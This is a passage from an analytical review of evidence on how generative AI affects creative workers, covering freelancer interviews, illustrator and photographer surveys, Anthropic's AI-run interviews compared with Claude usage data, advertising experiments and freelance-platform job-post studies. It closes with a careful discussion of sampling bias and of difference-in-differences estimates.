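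Avoiding AI doesn't help a freelancer whose competitors use it. For example, a hypothetical logo designer sells ten logos a month at $50 each, and each takes her ten hours. With AI, a logo takes two hours. If her competitors use AI, the price falls in proportion to the time, to $10, whether or not she uses it.

| | Competitors work by hand (a logo costs $50) | Competitors use AI (a logo costs $10) |
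|---|---|---|
| She works by hand | $500 for 100 hours | $100 for 100 hours |
| She uses AI | $500 for 20 hours | $100 for 20 hours |

The designer is better off using AI whatever her competitors do, because she earns the same money in a fifth of the time. But once they all use it, she earns $100 a month instead of $500. Her hourly rate is still $5, but she has 80 empty hours, and she would have to sell a total of 50 logos a month to fill them. Her competitors have empty hours too, so clients would have to buy five times as many logos altogether to keep everyone busy. The price need not fall as far as the time does, particularly if clients value a designer's taste or reliability, but it probably falls a long way if they see little difference between logos.

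Several participants described falling prices. A student who had given up graphic design for academic writing said the freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now doing it for one, two or three. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said. A business student who does graphic and web design said that images and content ideas were now normally free.

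Another participant, a 30-year-old who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing while caring for her sick mother, described how it happens in a negotiation. A client offers less than she expected, and when she asks why, the client says, "I can do this with AI, too." This can lower the offer even if the client never uses AI for the job. Suppose the client could produce an acceptable design in 15 minutes and values an hour at $40. Doing the job alone would cost the client $10, so the client has no reason to pay a freelancer more than that unless her design is better. The client may be exaggerating what the software can do, but a freelancer with few other orders may not dare to call the bluff. Hasan notes that a task can lose value because a client believes AI can do it, whether or not AI does it well.

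The study proposes this link between adoption and prices but does not measure it. The interviews include freelancers who use AI and reports of falling prices, but only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The former designer who told the story about logos blamed new and inexperienced freelancers first, and then template platforms such as Canva together with AI. Freelance platforms also have far more workers than jobs, which would keep prices low without any new software. Hasan suggests tracking the price offered for the same type of task over time and asking clients whether claims about AI affect their offers. Economists have already measured falls in the number of freelance job posts, but the proposed link concerns what each job pays.

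His participants also noticed that clients were buying a different service. A graphic designer said many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, and she then has to redo it in her own way. A developer said clients build 60% to 70% of a piece of software with AI and get stuck, and finishing it takes somebody fairly senior. These clients get the first draft almost free and pay a person only for the smaller, harder part. Beginners who could have written the first draft but can't fix a bad one have nothing to offer them.

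### Copywriters who lost work

Copywriters describe the same change from writing text to repairing it. In *AI Killed My Job*, a series in the newsletter Blood in the Machine, the journalist Merchant publishes first-hand accounts of how AI has affected people's work. The series turned to copywriters in December 2025, after covering tech workers, translators and artists. In the blog post *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, Willison (2025) counts 12 professional copywriters in that instalment, all of whom said that AI had wrecked their careers.

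One copywriter, who had once expected a full career and been able to offer other people jobs, called AI "really dehumanizing" and felt "relegated to someone who edits AI". The copywriter still has work, in which the software drafts and a person checks and corrects, an arrangement that agency managers often describe with approval. A researcher who recorded only who did what might well label this augmentation. But the copywriter experienced it as a demotion, and may no longer be able to employ others.

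Merchant sought out people harmed by AI, so the 12 accounts can't be used to estimate how many copywriters have lost work. But one full-time copywriter for software companies said in an online discussion of the piece that clients try to produce the text with AI, don't like the results, and then hire the copywriter for a project as large as before at current rates. These accounts can all be true, because a company with a complicated product needs different copy from a shop that wants 200 product descriptions.

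*A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses AI as the latest episode in an old struggle in which employers use new machines as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers. Merchant, a journalist, has also written a sympathetic book about the Luddites, the English craftsmen who fought new machinery in the early 19th century. Yet after interviewing hundreds of workers, Merchant doesn't claim that AI has replaced people on a huge scale. *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (Merchant, 2026) says that instead of replacing tens of millions of workers, AI is "mostly making them miserable". This is a notable concession from a critic who collects stories of lost jobs.

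Writers can also lose income without AI affecting their main work. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income. One reason was the loss of other work that had allowed them to write novels.

### Illustrators and photographers

The Association of Photographers, whose members are mostly in Britain and the rest of Europe, repeated a 2025 survey in 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58% of respondents had lost commissions to generative AI. Only about 20% of the association's 3,000 or so professional members responded, so about 350 photographers, or 12% of the membership, reported a loss. The true share of members who lost commissions would be 12% if none of the nonrespondents had lost one and 92% if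 all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but narrowing the range would require some knowledge of why people didn't reply.

The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Beijing daily 新京报, reports that 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. If the question covers any loss so far, some of that rise would happen even at a steady rate of loss, because the share can only grow over time among the same people. The respondents may also have differed between the two years.

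Clients had put AI-generated images into the briefs or reference boards of 62% of the illustrators, and had asked 36% to trace, alter or redraw such images. The Bangladeshi designer had a similar experience in a poorer market. Thirty-one per cent had been pressured to accept lower fees, and 27% to deliver sooner. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, four in ten put the loss over the previous 12 months at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. More than half of all respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in that time. The association warns against blaming AI for all of this, since the economy is weak and clients have been squeezing creative budgets for years. Its summary, quoted in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026), lists "tighter budgets" alongside lost commissions.

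The Association of Illustrators intended from the start to use its survey results in campaigning and in talks with the government. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, asks people to share the survey through creative networks, though it also invites illustrators whom AI has not affected at all. The association says that more responses make the evidence stronger. That would be true of a random sample, but when people choose whether to answer, more responses reduce random error but not any bias.

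### A survey of 378 visual artists

The most detailed academic survey has a similar weakness, which Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) acknowledge in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. They surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, including illustrators, graphic designers, animators and tattoo artists. Three quarters make their living mainly from art. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited 35 of them through flyers at a convention and through trusted artists. The other 343 came through social media and first had to show a portfolio or other evidence of their profession, which kept out impostors and bots. The survey was open to anyone who had earned any income from visual art, so people who had lost their jobs could take part.

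Eighty-five per cent never used generative AI in their work, and 99% disliked it. They reported these effects on their careers:

| Effect that artists reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Less power to negotiate as individuals | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter expected turnaround times | 33% |

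Larger shares of artists reported general impressions than things they could check in an invoice or a calendar. The 90% could be an early warning, since opportunities may shrink before income does, or it could reflect the general mood among people who strongly dislike the technology. The 54% and the 33% are better evidence, although the artists may be wrong about the cause.

Many artists evidently believe that AI has lowered their pay or shortened their deadlines even though they never use it for work. If 85% never use it and 54% say it has lowered their income, at least 39% must belong to both groups (85 + 54 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 18% never use AI and face shorter deadlines. Respondents could skip questions, so these minimums are approximate.

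The way Jiang and colleagues recruited respondents may have raised all the shares. They told artists that the survey concerned the effects of AI on the workplace, and they acknowledge that people with strong negative views are more likely to answer such a call. If AI had reduced the income of 30 in every 100 artists, and 30% of those artists but only 10% of the others responded, nine of the 16 responses (56%) would report lower income. Nobody knows the response rates, so the 54% may be nearly right or far too high.

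The artists' networks may also have affected the results. About two thirds of the respondents identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. In the British illustrators' survey, 60% of those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest. If two thirds of those illustrators had belonged to such groups, the overall figure would have been 52% instead of 46%. The mix of respondents can therefore change a result by several points even when everyone answers truthfully.

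Recruitment has an even larger effect on figures for AI use. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports that 58% of 1,033 creatives surveyed by Envato, a company that sells products to them, used AI every day. At most 15% of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues could have done so. The surveys' different dates explain some of the gap, and "creatives" is a broader category than visual artists. Illustrators have long used AI less than others. In a January 2024 survey described in The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*, only one illustrator in ten had used it at work, whereas ten of the 11 design and media freelancers Hasan interviewed used it. No single percentage describes how many creative workers use AI. Even among Envato's respondents, only one in four reported any financial benefit, and Envato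 had little reason to understate that figure because it sells products to creatives.

### What clients and bosses want

One illustrator, explaining their answer, wrote that publishers strictly enforce rules against AI but advertising clients are less strict, and mentioned the growing number of AI-made advertisements in the subway. About a third of all respondents said their superiors or clients encouraged the use of AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said neither. Some chose "neither" because different clients wanted different things.

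Encouragement to use AI came mostly from employers. An interface designer who had worked for a large corporation wrote that the company pushed AI heavily as the more efficient way to work. A respondent in media and marketing recalled a boss saying that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Every department that tried to comply reported that the software did some things adequately and others much worse, but the instruction stayed in place. An art director thought only the chief executive and the staff directly below seemed to like the technology.

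Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged AI because they worried about copyright, confidentiality, quality or their reputation. Hasan's freelancers, by contrast, had clients who used AI as an argument for paying less. The difference may be that the two groups sell different things. A publisher who commissions a book cover wants a particular artist's drawing and clear rights to it, while a small business that buys a five-dollar logo may care about neither. A less reassuring possibility is that freelancers know only the views of the clients they still have. Clients who are happy with AI images may have stopped ordering, so freelancers' answers would leave them out.

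A few respondents described losing a job or leaving the trade. "They fired me," wrote an art director who also worked as a concept artist. A costume designer and illustrator was planning a doctorate in another field after seeing an employer use ChatGPT in place of the designer's work. A graphic designer lived on a single freelance contract so specialised that it was hard to replace, and attributed this to luck. These short answers give no detail about the firms or the sequence of events, so they are weaker evidence of the cause than an interview could be.

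### Refusing to use AI

An illustrator who refuses to use AI and still has clients is neither augmented nor replaced by it in the usual sense. The augmentation argument assumes that workers use AI, and the replacement argument usually assumes that software does the task instead of them. She still does the whole task by hand, her output is unchanged, and AI's effect on her income depends on other people.

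Some artists tried generative AI tools and stopped using them. One illustrator and designer found that the tools consistently failed to produce usable still images or short animations, though this may change as the software improves. Another artist gave up Midjourney after learning that its developers had used artists' work without permission, an objection that better images would not resolve. Avoiding AI also takes continual effort, because software companies keep adding it to programs that artists already use. One designer had not updated Photoshop for a long time and kept switching off new features, while an illustrator had stopped using Adobe's products entirely. Artists who never generate images may still have to work from them. Clients gave one 3D artist AI images as a starting point.

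Refusing to use AI can help an artist's business. One illustrator had built a clientele partly of people who wanted work made without AI, and another said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers. Many conventions ban AI art from the areas where artists sell their work. A scientific illustrator warned that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone they caught using it.

This market depends on buyers knowing who has used AI, which is becoming harder. According to May, over half of the creatives in Envato's survey don't tell their clients when they use it. If clients can't distinguish hand-made work from work that only looks hand-made, they have little reason to pay more for hand-made work, and an artist who spends ten hours on a picture competes with one who spends two. Honest artists then have to prove how they worked. One respondent now records the making of most pieces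 for fear of being falsely accused of using AI, which adds unpaid work.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask "whether workers want to be 'augmented' in the first place", and should help artists who don't want to use AI instead of designing better AI for them. The question matters because an artist who enjoys drawing and now spends the day correcting generated pictures may be worse off even at the same pay, which a measure of output alone would miss. But respecting an artist's refusal doesn't stop clients from ordering elsewhere, as the illustrators' reports of lower income suggest. Refusing works best for people whose buyers want human work, can check that they are getting it and will pay for the extra hours. In Hasan's study, nobody selling logos for a few dollars described having such buyers.

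## Interviews run by an AI, compared with usage records

Nearly all the visual artists who answered Jiang and colleagues' survey disliked generative AI. Another large study of creative workers probably leans toward favourable views. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had Claude interview 1,250 people about their use of AI and published the results in December 2025. Because the company also analyses records of how people use Claude, it could compare what workers say about AI with what Claude users do.

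### How Claude held the interviews

Anthropic (2025) calls its interviewing tool Anthropic Interviewer. The company's researchers gave Claude the aims of the study, their hypotheses about each group of workers and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted the questions and the researchers edited them. Claude then interviewed each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers. Afterwards a researcher analysed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI program grouped the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one.

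This is a semi-structured interview without a human interviewer, which removes the cost that usually keeps such studies small. Anthropic has since used the tool with almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. But 15 minutes leaves little time to follow up on a remark about lost work, whereas Li and colleagues spent about an hour with each designer.

The sample consisted of 1,000 workers from all kinds of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. All came through crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid tasks online, though each had another main job. Anthropic warns that people recruited this way may be more positive about AI, or more experienced with it, than other workers.

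About 60 of the 125 creatives were writers and 26 were visual artists. The remaining 39 or so included filmmakers, designers, musicians, craft workers and others, so there can't have been many designers. Another 140 or so people in the general sample worked in arts, design, entertainment or media, more than in the entire creative sample.

### What the creatives said

Among the creatives, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work. A web content writer had gone from 2,000 polished words a day to well over 5,000. A photographer now delivered pictures in about three weeks instead of 12 and spent some of the saved time on edits they previously had no time for.

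Seventy per cent mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of their AI use. Many also worried about income, and a voice actor said that parts of the trade, such as industrial voice work, had "essentially died". One artist feared having to sell AI-generated pictures to keep up, a dilemma similar to the one Hasan's freelancers described.

The clearest account of displacement came from a creative director who used to pay a product photographer $2,000 a day and no longer hires that person. "I fully understand that my gain is another creative's loss," the director said. Agency staff have described similar cases, but often the shoots had never taken place or nobody said who used to do the work. Here the photographer had been doing paid work, and the director who ended it gave the reason. The interview excerpt doesn't include the number of days, so the size of the loss is unknown.

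Software also rated the emotions in each transcript. Visual artists and game developers were highly satisfied but also quite worried, while designers were mostly frustrated and had low satisfaction. The designers' result may come from only a handful of people, though designers in the blender experiment were also less satisfied after their hour with AI. The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds* describes a chart in which creatives were pessimistic about the displacement of artists and writers but more optimistic about practical uses such as photo editing.

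### Who was in control

All 125 creatives wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Anthropic published the transcripts, so other researchers could examine these claims.

Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026), in *Who's driving?*, noticed that some interviewees described handing over much of a project and then insisted that they were fully in charge, and suspected that these people were deceiving themselves. The team removed five transcripts that did not fit and gave the other 120 to nine creative professionals from related fields, nearly all with more than 25 years' experience. The judges read how each interviewee used AI and what had happened in a recent project, but not the interviewee's answer about who made the creative decisions. On average they credited AI with about 32%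 of ideation, meaning the path from first idea to finished work, and 24% of authorship. In a quarter of the transcripts they put AI's share of authorship at 40% or more.

A client asked one interviewee, a freelance photographer and graphic designer, to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. Photoshop's AI did this in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The freelancer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time, but the judge gave AI 90 for ideation and 90 for authorship. The ideation score seems hard to justify, because the client thought of the tape and the heart.

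Vintar and colleagues say their results only "weakly support" their hypothesis. One person judged each field, and the design judge gave AI no authorship at all because it cannot legally be an author. The team also found more phrases about AI in the parts of the interviews where people explained how they used it than in the parts where they said who was in charge, but the questions probably caused some of that difference. The share of work credited to AI would also be a poor measure of lost income. The dress took 15 minutes whoever was in control, and a freelancer who charged by the hour would have earned less for it.

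### How Anthropic sorts conversations

In the general workforce sample, 65% of people described AI's main role in their work as augmenting and 35% as automating. Anthropic compared these figures with its records of conversations with Claude, in which 47% were augmentation and 49% automation. Augmentation here refers only to how people work with AI.

The second pair of figures comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations from Claude's website. A Claude model sorted them into five types:

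| Type of conversation | What the user does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on the user's own work | Augmentation |

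Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to distinguish. Anthropic counts it as automation when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, but a copywriter who asks for a headline and then for a shorter one might well call that collaboration. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic called the distinction "subtle". The automation share also depends on which model sorts the data. When Appel and colleagues sorted the same data with an older Claude model, the share was 45% instead of 49%, which alone would reduce the gap between the interviews and the records from 14 percentage points to 10.

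### Why the two sets of figures differ

Anthropic offers five possible explanations. One is that the two samples contain different people. The records also cover much more than work. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coursework made up 19% of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 and personal use another 35%. If the mix was similar in August, when Anthropic collected the 47% and 49% figures, about half of those conversations were not for work. A student who has Claude write an essay raises the automation share, but the interviews were with professionals.

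Users may also keep working after the chat ends. HR Dive quotes Anthropic's example of someone who asks Claude for a complete memo, which looks like automation, and then edits it alone. Or they may use different AI products for different tasks. Designers in particular may do most of their AI work in image generators, and that work would not appear in Claude's records.

Only the remaining two explanations attribute the difference to the interviewees. People may describe their habits inaccurately, or they may experience their use of AI as more collaborative than their conversations with it look. Both are plausible, since workers who fear looking replaceable have reason to play down what AI does.

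A simpler reason not to expect the figures to match is that the 65% is a share of people, while the 47% is a share of conversations. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations with Claude. Sixty-five of them collaborate with it in six of their conversations, and the other 35 do so in two. If asked about AI's main role, 65% will correctly answer that it augments their work, but only 460 of the 1,000 conversations, or 46%, will be collaborative. A gap this large can arise even if everyone describes their use accurately, so it is weak evidence that workers misreport.

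To find out whether they do, researchers need the same person's answers and records. In June, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey respondents to as many as 20 of their own Claude sessions each, but used the link mainly to study expectations. The people who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job security. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance above 60%. Employed designers and agency managers have expressed the same worry about juniors.

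The respondents were frequent Claude users. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women, so they are unlike the staff of a typical design department. One answer is still relevant to displacement, because 27% said that AI had saved them the cost of services they would otherwise have had to buy. Some of these services may have been logos and advertising copy, and others may have been legal advice or bookkeeping.

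### The latest usage figures

The split between augmentation and automation has moved back and forth since Anthropic began tracking it.

| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, PPC Land reported. If Anthropic had compared its interviews with the November records, the gap in augmentation would have been 13 points instead of 18. Anthropic suggests that new Claude features such as memory may have encouraged collaboration, though it also changed the sorting model again between August and November.

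In March Anthropic added that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and more often worked through tasks with it than newer users did. The company acknowledged possible survivor bias, since people who had given up on Claude were missing from the data.

Tasks in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations accounted for 10.2% of conversations with Claude in January 2025, 9.4% in March and 8.5% in August. The share rose in November, mainly because people used Claude more for copyediting and writing fiction. These percentages are based on the task, not the user's profession, so they include an accountant polishing a short story. In the June data, more than 80% of conversations that produced creative writing were personal. The figures are therefore weak evidence about professional writers and even weaker evidence about designers.

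In the June report, 81% of the conversations that produced blog posts or articles were for work. The median conversation of this kind had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's ordinary chat and its office product, Cowork. In Claude Code, where Claude works more independently, the median session had one instruction from the user. Much the same writing task can be collaborative in one product and almost fully automated in another, so how a writer describes using AI in an interview may depend on which product the employer has bought.

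Interviews miss some automated use because no worker is involved. Companies also connect Claude directly to their own software, and Appel and colleagues classified 77% of that use as automation in August 2025. Anthropic found that the share had fallen sharply by February 2026. If a retailer's system writes product descriptions without a copywriter, a researcher who interviews copywriters about how they use AI will not hear about it.

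Neither pair of percentages measures lost jobs. The creative director's work on a product picture could count as augmentation even though the photographer lost the commission.

### What people tell an AI interviewer

Anthropic acknowledges that people may answer differently when they know an AI is interviewing them about AI. After the interviews, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at five or more out of seven. These ratings suggest that participants found the conversation pleasant, but they don't show whether participants answered fully and truthfully.

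A second independent analysis, *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026), gives some reason to think they were frank, at least about using AI. It examined all 1,250 transcripts for ways in which using AI hides what a worker did. People told Claude things they kept from managers and clients. A software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, said nothing to the employer and enjoyed a longer weekend. Consultants hid their time savings from clients who paid a fixed price. This concealment may delay displacement, since an employer can't cut hours it doesn't know are spare and a client has less reason to ask for a discount.

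In 58% of creatives' transcripts, AI hid or could have hidden how much work had gone into the result, compared with 38% in the general workforce and 15% among scientists. A language model coded the transcripts, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two people who checked 50 of them. But only five of those 50 came from creatives, and the 58% includes cases in which the person never mentioned hiding anything.

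The owner of a small handyman business described the same thing from the client's side. After realising the company's graphic designer was using AI, the owner started writing her instructions as if prompting the software directly. "Really ought to just skip the middleman, to tell the truth," the owner said. The designer still had the work and may not have known that her client was thinking of doing without her. If interviewed, she might have said that AI helped her.

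Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that people confided in Claude because it had no stake in their competence and could not punish them. This is plausible for admissions about using AI, since an AI interviewer is unlikely to seem disapproving, but it may not hold for criticism. Someone who thinks AI is useless may be more polite to Claude than to a human interviewer, and an artist who refuses to use AI may decline the interview. People could also be less candid in future, because Northeastern University (2026) reported that one of its researchers had linked some of the published interviews to real people.

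Other research on AI interviewers doesn't yet settle the matter. *SparkMe* (2026) recruited 70 workers through the freelance platform Upwork, ten of them creative and content professionals, and randomly assigned each to one of two AI interviewers. This can show which software asks better questions, but not what the workers would have told a person. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reviewed 15 sessions in which people reflected on an AI interviewer, and concluded that such bots change the interviewer's influence on answers "in nuanced ways". The paper acknowledges that the person who ran the sessions had helped build the bot, which may have discouraged criticism.

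Anthropic is in a similar position. It sells the product, set the questions and built the interviewer and the software that counted the answers. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* points out that the company also has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. But evidence of lost jobs could make AI look unwelcome as well as powerful, so the company's interests conflict. It has published some unwelcome findings. For *Working with AI* (2026), its economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and the interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

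In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, and reported on a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude's usage data. An experiment could test whether designers' interview answers depend on who interviews them or on knowing who is paying for the research. Researchers could randomly assign designers to a human or an AI interviewer, tell only half of each group which company was paying, and ask everyone whether there was anyone they had stopped hiring.

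## Experiments and freelance-market records

Interviewees can only give their own impressions of how fast they work and how many orders they get, whether a person or a chatbot asks the questions. Researchers have also measured both. Some have studied individual output on tasks by randomly assigning people to different ways of working and comparing what they produced. Others have studied demand by counting the jobs that clients posted on freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT appeared.

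### Making advertisements with an AI partner

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,234 Americans recruited online in October 2024. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each person with either another participant or an AI agent, a program that could act on its own in the shared workspace. The agent chatted with its partner, wrote and edited text, and chose or generated pictures, but only the person could submit a finished ad. People in human pairs could also generate pictures with AI, so the experiment compares human and AI partners rather than work with and without AI.

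People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner, or about 5.8 against 3.9, given the total of 11,024 ads. Two people working together therefore made about 7.7 ads, compared with 5.8 for one person and an AI, so the AI did part of a second person's job. An employer who wanted a fixed number of such ads would need about a third fewer working hours (1 − 1/1.5). Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the AI's help and how much from the time two strangers need to agree.

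A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. They rated the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower, and were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of ad did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Ju and Aral argue that better text raised the click rate by about 1% and that the overall comparison hides this gain. Only 0.14% of views led to a click, so the gain amounts to one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views. Few clients would notice that, which makes the time saved the more important result.

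Participants with an AI partner also sent 56% more messages than those in human pairs, a larger share of them about the task, and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with an average of 50% in human pairs. This resembles the delegation that Clarke and Joffe's agency staff described in interviews. The ads made with AI were also more alike, especially when people delegated more. Some advertising workers had already said that ChatGPT's ideas were alike.

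The participants were members of the public who earned $9 and a chance to win $100. Their AI partner used GPT-4o and made pictures with DALL-E 3. Both models are now old, so newer ones may not share its weakness with images. Art directors at agencies might also gain more or less from working with AI than these participants did.

### Experts, beginners and audiences

In an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024), summarised in *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), experts and non-experts wrote advertisements without AI, with a language model that drafted the text, or with a model that only commented on their own drafts. The researchers measured quality by clicks on social media. Non-experts who got comments caught up with the experts, while experts who started from the AI's draft did worse than experts with no AI.

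This supports the senior creative staff who say that ideas should start with a person, and it is a warning for agencies that give the brief to AI first. But when an amateur can match a professional after some automated feedback, clients have a reason to pay professionals less. Experienced copywriters may therefore lose work even if they are right about how to write.

Companies can also test many more AI versions than human ones. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes three marketing campaigns in which the best AI-refined message outperformed the best human one by 36% to 47%. In two of the campaigns, however, the researchers tested far more AI-refined messages than human ones (10 against 3, and 25 against 7). If both kinds had been equally good, an AI-refined message would still have come first more than three quarters of the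 time (10/13 and 25/32). The extra attempts also inflate the margin, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of a typical AI message. Still, the company paying for the campaign benefits from being able to test more messages cheaply.

Results also depend on who judges the writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers with postgraduate training competed with AI at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the AI had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human text in 83% of comparisons. After the researchers trained the AI further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its text in 62%. The 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI's writing under both conditions. Literary imitation differs from advertising, but advertisers usually pay for the reaction of ordinary readers, so a copywriter's professional judgement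 that AI copy is poor protects the copywriter only if the client agrees.

### How to measure a fall in demand

None of these experiments includes clients who can order less, pay less or do the work themselves. Freelance platforms have many such clients. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains why AI's effects should appear there before they do in ordinary employment statistics. A salaried job bundles many tasks, some of which AI can't do, and its contract is slow to change, whereas a platform client buys one short project at a time.

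Platform orders also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak economy. Economists allow for this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period. Suppose clients post 1,000 writing jobs before ChatGPT's release and 720 in a similar period afterwards. Posts for manual work, such as copying figures into a spreadsheet, fall from 1,000 to 900. If writing had followed the same course as manual work, there would have been 900 writing posts, so the fall attributed to ChatGPT is

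1 − (720/1,000) ÷ (900/1,000) = 1 − 0.72/0.90 = 20%

The raw fall in writing posts is 28%, but part of it would have happened anyway.

The calculation depends on the assumption that both kinds of work would have changed at the same rate without ChatGPT. Researchers can't test this directly, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the release. The estimate can also be wrong if AI affects the comparison group. If ChatGPT had removed 50 of the manual posts, the true benchmark would be 950 and the true fall in writing 24%. If clients had instead used the money they saved on writing to buy more manual work, the benchmark would be too high and the estimated 20% fall too large.

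### Fewer posts for writing

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, studied job posts on a leading global freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding, which they class as "automation-prone", had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The data run from July 2021 to July 2023, so the results reflect only the earliest tools.

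The working-paper version of Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) breaks these averages down. Writing fell by 30%, software and web development by 21% and engineering by 10%. Graphic design fell by 18% and 3D modelling by 16%. The comparison group was data entry, video services and audio services. This was reasonable for 2023, but repeating the study now would require a different group, because software can make video and copy a voice. Falls were larger in the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes another cause less likely.

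Clients hired someone for as few as a quarter of the jobs posted on the platform. If clients who used to post a job and hire nobody now try ChatGPT first, the number of posts could fall without any freelancer losing income.

### Losses per freelancer

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, those who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting got 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations and earned 5.2% less. For design, image editing and art, the declines after the release of the first image generators were 2.1% and 5.2%. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is about $10 a month.

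The gap between a fall of 2% and one of 21% or 30% may come partly from freelancers leaving the market. The studies also cover different periods, and probably different platforms. If 100 writers share 100 jobs, then the number of jobs falls to 80 and 18 writers leave, the remaining 82 have 0.98 jobs each. That is about 2% fewer per writer, although the total number of jobs fell by 20%. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a study that found a similar pattern in another freelance market. Writing and translation jobs and the number of active freelancers both fell after ChatGPT's release, with jobs falling faster.

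Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, so they could not see freelancers who had already closed their accounts. This is a form of the survivor bias that affects interviews, and it probably makes the study understate the loss. They also could not see work that some freelancers may have found outside Upwork.

Their most surprising result is that freelancers with more past jobs, higher earnings or better ratings lost at least as much as the others, and there are signs that they lost more. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have adopted AI sooner and gained more from it, and that the best ones charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared. Most of the Bangladeshi freelancers who saw AI replacing work thought it would replace other people, especially the less skilled. The Upwork records don't support that confidence, at least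 for writing and design in the first months.

### Skills that lost and skills that gained

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided the market much more finely, sorting over 3 million posts from a leading platform, dated from January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 groups of skills. Using GPT-4o, they labelled 12 groups as substitutable, meaning a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. Another 59 were complementary, because the model could at least halve an expert's time but a non-expert still couldn't do the job. The remaining 45 were unaffected.

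On this platform, posts for substitutable skills such as writing fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected skills. Much of this gap came from growth in the unaffected groups, where posts rose by 17%. In absolute terms, substitutable posts fell by about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues give 7% because they subtract 17 from 24, but percentage changes compound.

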